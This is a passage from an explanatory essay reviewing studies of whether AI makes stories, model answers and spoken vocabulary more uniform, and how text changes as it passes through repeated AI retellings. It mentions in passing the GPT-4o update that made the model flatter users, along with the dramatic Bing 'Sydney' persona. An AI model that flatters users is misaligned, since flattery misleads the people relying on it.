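For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 100 × 24 ÷ 25 = 96, though real lists are much longer. Among people writing alone, the scores spanned 8.1 points, so AI ideas made stories more alike by about a tenth of that range, which is a real but modest loss of variety.

Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained the most from the AI's ideas, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because individual writers do better with AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. As with the students trapped on an app, looking only at the benefit to each person misses the harm to the group.

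How much variety disappears depends on how people use the AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories became more alike in genre when people left the ideas and outline to AI, but not significantly so when people took part in that work. Although these AI-led stories were more alike as a group, each one mixed more genres, averaging 4.07 compared with 3.45 for people writing alone. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) similarly found less variety among essays and stories when ChatGPT did most of the writing.

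Other experiments suggest the loss is avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten AI personas write the plot ideas. The resulting stories were as varied as the ones people wrote alone. This suggests that much of the uniformity comes from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions.

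*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI systems, or both. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but steadily lost variety, while the mixed networks began with less variety and ended with the most. Measuring only the first few rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion about which of these two groups was more varied.

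The gap is larger when AI writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most such studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, whereas many users write with AI's help. Research on human-AI writing has also covered only a few combinations of models, tasks and users, according to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026).

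### Do different models give the same answers?

Even if varied personas can preserve variety, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) cast doubt in *Artificial Hivemind* on whether a choice of models from competing companies would. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' conversations with chatbots, such as requests for slogans and metaphors, and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

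Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question what these figures mean in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was close to zero. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20–32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity.

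They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest used many less common metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarise this variety with an "effective number" of metaphors, which is the number of equally common metaphors that would be just as varied. If each metaphor has a share p of the total,

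effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Suppose 80% of answers use a river and ten other metaphors have 2% each. There are eleven metaphors, but the effective number of metaphors is 2.6. In the newer models' answers, the effective number was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when the researchers left out answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. The dispute is therefore partly about how to describe the results, since both teams found that one metaphor dominates.

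Neither result shows that models are less varied than people, because the original study didn't collect people's answers to the same requests. Many people would probably compare time to a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made answers more varied, so users could recover some variety without waiting for companies to retrain their models.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

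Studies of AI-assisted writing can't establish whether people absorb anything from AI, because a writer can paste in words without adopting them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by studying unscripted speech. The revised version of their paper, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analyses 824,634 podcast episodes, with data up to April 2026.

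The researchers first had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people, to see which words the models added most. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said each word if ChatGPT had never existed, using a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend as that word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the mix predicts a word in 1% of episodes and the word occurs in 1.44%, its use is 44% above the prediction.

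| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is fairly well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%, but the increase across all subjects was weak, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most favoured, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out at various earlier dates, they found no comparable rise.

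Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% if it had used the alternative. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

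People copy one another's words to a similar extent in conversation, so the chatbot did not have an unusually strong influence on any individual. But a popular chatbot can spread a word further than a person can, because it talks to millions of people rather than a few a day. The experiment lasted only one session, however, and the podcasts cover only English-speaking hosts and guests.

These results are good evidence that AI can pass cultural variants to people by a different route from the one in the paperclip story. Nobody set out to make people say "delve", and no system needed them to say it to achieve a goal. The models' frequent use of the word was probably a side effect of training. But the side effect was small, and a change in vocabulary doesn't establish that beliefs or values spread in the same way.

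### What survives repeated retelling

Text may also pass through several AI systems before anyone reads it. For instance, one system might summarise a news report and another might rewrite the summary. Researchers study this with a version of the telephone game, in which each player repeats a message to the next.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave six models 20 texts by people and had them rephrase, continue or take inspiration from each text 50 times in a row. They were looking for attractors, states towards which texts drift wherever they start. For each property, such as how toxic or how long a text was, they fitted a line:

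value after a chain = I + s × starting value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains approach an attractor at I ÷ (1 − s), and the attractor's strength is 1 − s. Two invented examples show the difference between a strong attractor and a weak one.

| Attractor | Start | After one chain | After two chains | Final resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (I = 0.02, s = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
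| Weak (I = 0.10, s = 0.8) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly fell close to zero. Texts drifted most when models had the most freedom, such as when continuing a story, and least when models only had to rephrase. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine steps. Companies that test only single replies would miss such changes.

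Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used longer chains in *Lost Before Translation*. They wrote a short news story about a library renovation, containing 26 facts and details, and passed it through 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash in turn. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 items survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at about nine. If each retelling had lost the same share of the remaining items, about 21 would have been left after 20 steps.

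That plateau matters for the argument from selection, which depends on accurate copying. Once the models had shortened a story to its basics, they copied what was left almost perfectly. They tended to keep names and places but dropped quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt. When a text contained competing arguments, they kept the strong ones and lost weaker but valid ones. Asking the last model to write for a human reader did not restore the lost details.

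Each model's instructions were to pass on "the important parts", which explains some of this. People also simplify stories and drop doubts when they retell them. But emotional material often spreads well among people, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the models muted it. This partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that different ideas will do well among machines, though here the machines favoured calm material, while Twitter's ranking promoted anger. However, Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI chains kept human-like preferences for threats and gender stereotypes.

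Passing a text through different models doesn't necessarily preserve its message. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth between languages and found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion.

### What people choose to keep

Outside the laboratory, people and companies can reject what AI produces, whereas the retelling experiments pass on every text. For example, use of "delve" fell after newspapers and social media users began to mock it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers started avoiding words that made them sound like a chatbot. Use of other words common in ChatGPT's writing, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", rose and did not fall back.

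People can also keep a machine's discoveries because those discoveries are useful. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested whether groups of people would pass on problem-solving strategies that a machine had found. They did when the strategies were easy enough to teach and visibly worked better, so the machine caused a lasting and beneficial cultural change.

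Usefulness matters less in entertainment. Kommers and Holtzman (2026) argue in *AI as Entertainment* that AI-made culture already has a large audience. An AI-generated country song has topped a US Billboard chart, and Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams video, has had 165,268 paying subscribers. They also cite an August 2025 report estimating that Character.AI, where people chat with invented and famous characters, had 20 to 28 million monthly users. About 53% were under 25.

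Video feeds that contain only AI-made clips could provide a cleaner market test, because people who use them have chosen synthetic content. OpenAI's Sora is a TikTok-style app for making and sharing such clips, and Meta's Vibes is a similar feed. Early downloads would be weak evidence of lasting appeal, because many people try a new app out of curiosity. Continued use some months later would be better evidence, because users could watch videos made by people on the same phone instead. An app's failure wouldn't prove that viewers reject AI video, since the clips can also spread on ordinary platforms.

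People's choices also shape the models. Han and colleagues describe training on human feedback as a form of cultural selection. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is an example of this selection going wrong.

### Ideas that seemed to spread by themselves

Several episodes have led people to ask whether AI can spread ideas of its own. Most are anecdotes that became famous because they were strange or funny, so they are weak evidence of how common such episodes are.

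Sydney, the Bing persona that Kulveit and colleagues gave as an example, reached other companies' models through text that people had published. In 2023, users and journalists chose its most dramatic conversations to share, and developers train models on large collections of online writing. People therefore did much of the copying and selecting. A model can also imitate Sydney on request without adopting its behaviour.

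In 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Journalists wrote about the mistake, and a later summary drew on their coverage to give the advice again. The advice passed back and forth between people and software without anyone needing to believe it. Most people repeated the story as a joke, so counting everyone who heard it would greatly overstate the advice's influence.

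In 2025, some chatbot users described mystical personas that talked about spirals and awakening. These users posted prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character. This comes closer to a self-spreading idea because the persona's messages could encourage users to share them, although people still had to paste the prompts themselves. Public posts are a poor guide to how many people were affected, since one enthusiast can post hundreds of times and others may never post.

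Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, promoted a crude joke religion in 2024. Someone launched a cryptocurrency based on the joke, the bot endorsed it, and the currency's market value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. People had built the bot and traded the currency. The price doesn't measure belief in the religion, because people could buy the currency just hoping to resell it for more.

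Of these cases, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, comes closest to a culture in which machines write for other machines. But an agent's owner can tell it what to post, so even a popular post about machine religion might be a person's idea. The number of registered agents doesn't show whether the ideas are their own, because one person can run many agents. To show that, researchers would need to trace an idea from agent to agent and establish that the owners hadn't asked for it.

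The fear that ideas could escape the old limit on how much they harm people depends on whether machines could keep an idea spreading without human help. Suppose each copy of a persona leads to an average of 1.2 new copies, 1.0 of which come from people sharing prompts. The persona spreads while people take part. If they stop, each copy leads to only 0.2 new ones, and the persona soon disappears. None of the five cases shows that an idea could keep spreading among machines after people stopped helping it.

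### Change, uniformity and harm

The spread of a word favoured by AI can make language more varied at first. Suppose podcasters choose between "explore" and "delve", and "delve" starts out rare. The effective number used for the metaphors can also measure variety here.

| Share choosing "delve" | Effective number of words |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.38 |

Moving from 10% to 50% changes the language and makes it more varied. At 90%, the language has changed even more, but it is only as uniform as it was at the start. The podcast data are therefore strong evidence that language has changed, but showing that it has become more uniform would require measuring the whole vocabulary. The story experiments are evidence that stories become less varied when people use the same assistant in the same way. They don't establish that a country's literature has become more uniform,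 because they cover short tasks and the result varies with the design.

Evidence of harm is weaker still. Uniformity can be useful, as when everyone learns the same emergency number, and a chatbot that gave each user a different false belief would make culture more varied but worse. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* plausibly argues that varied ideas drive innovation and scientific discovery, but less variety among short stories doesn't show that discovery has slowed.

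Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the clearest harm when they tested readers. Compared with people who read the original text, those who read versions that had passed through the AI chains found them more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between viewpoints. The chains' hundred retellings are probably far more than most news goes through, but most of the loss came early, so shorter chains could do some of the same damage. Readers who find the result more credible also have little reason to look for what is missing.
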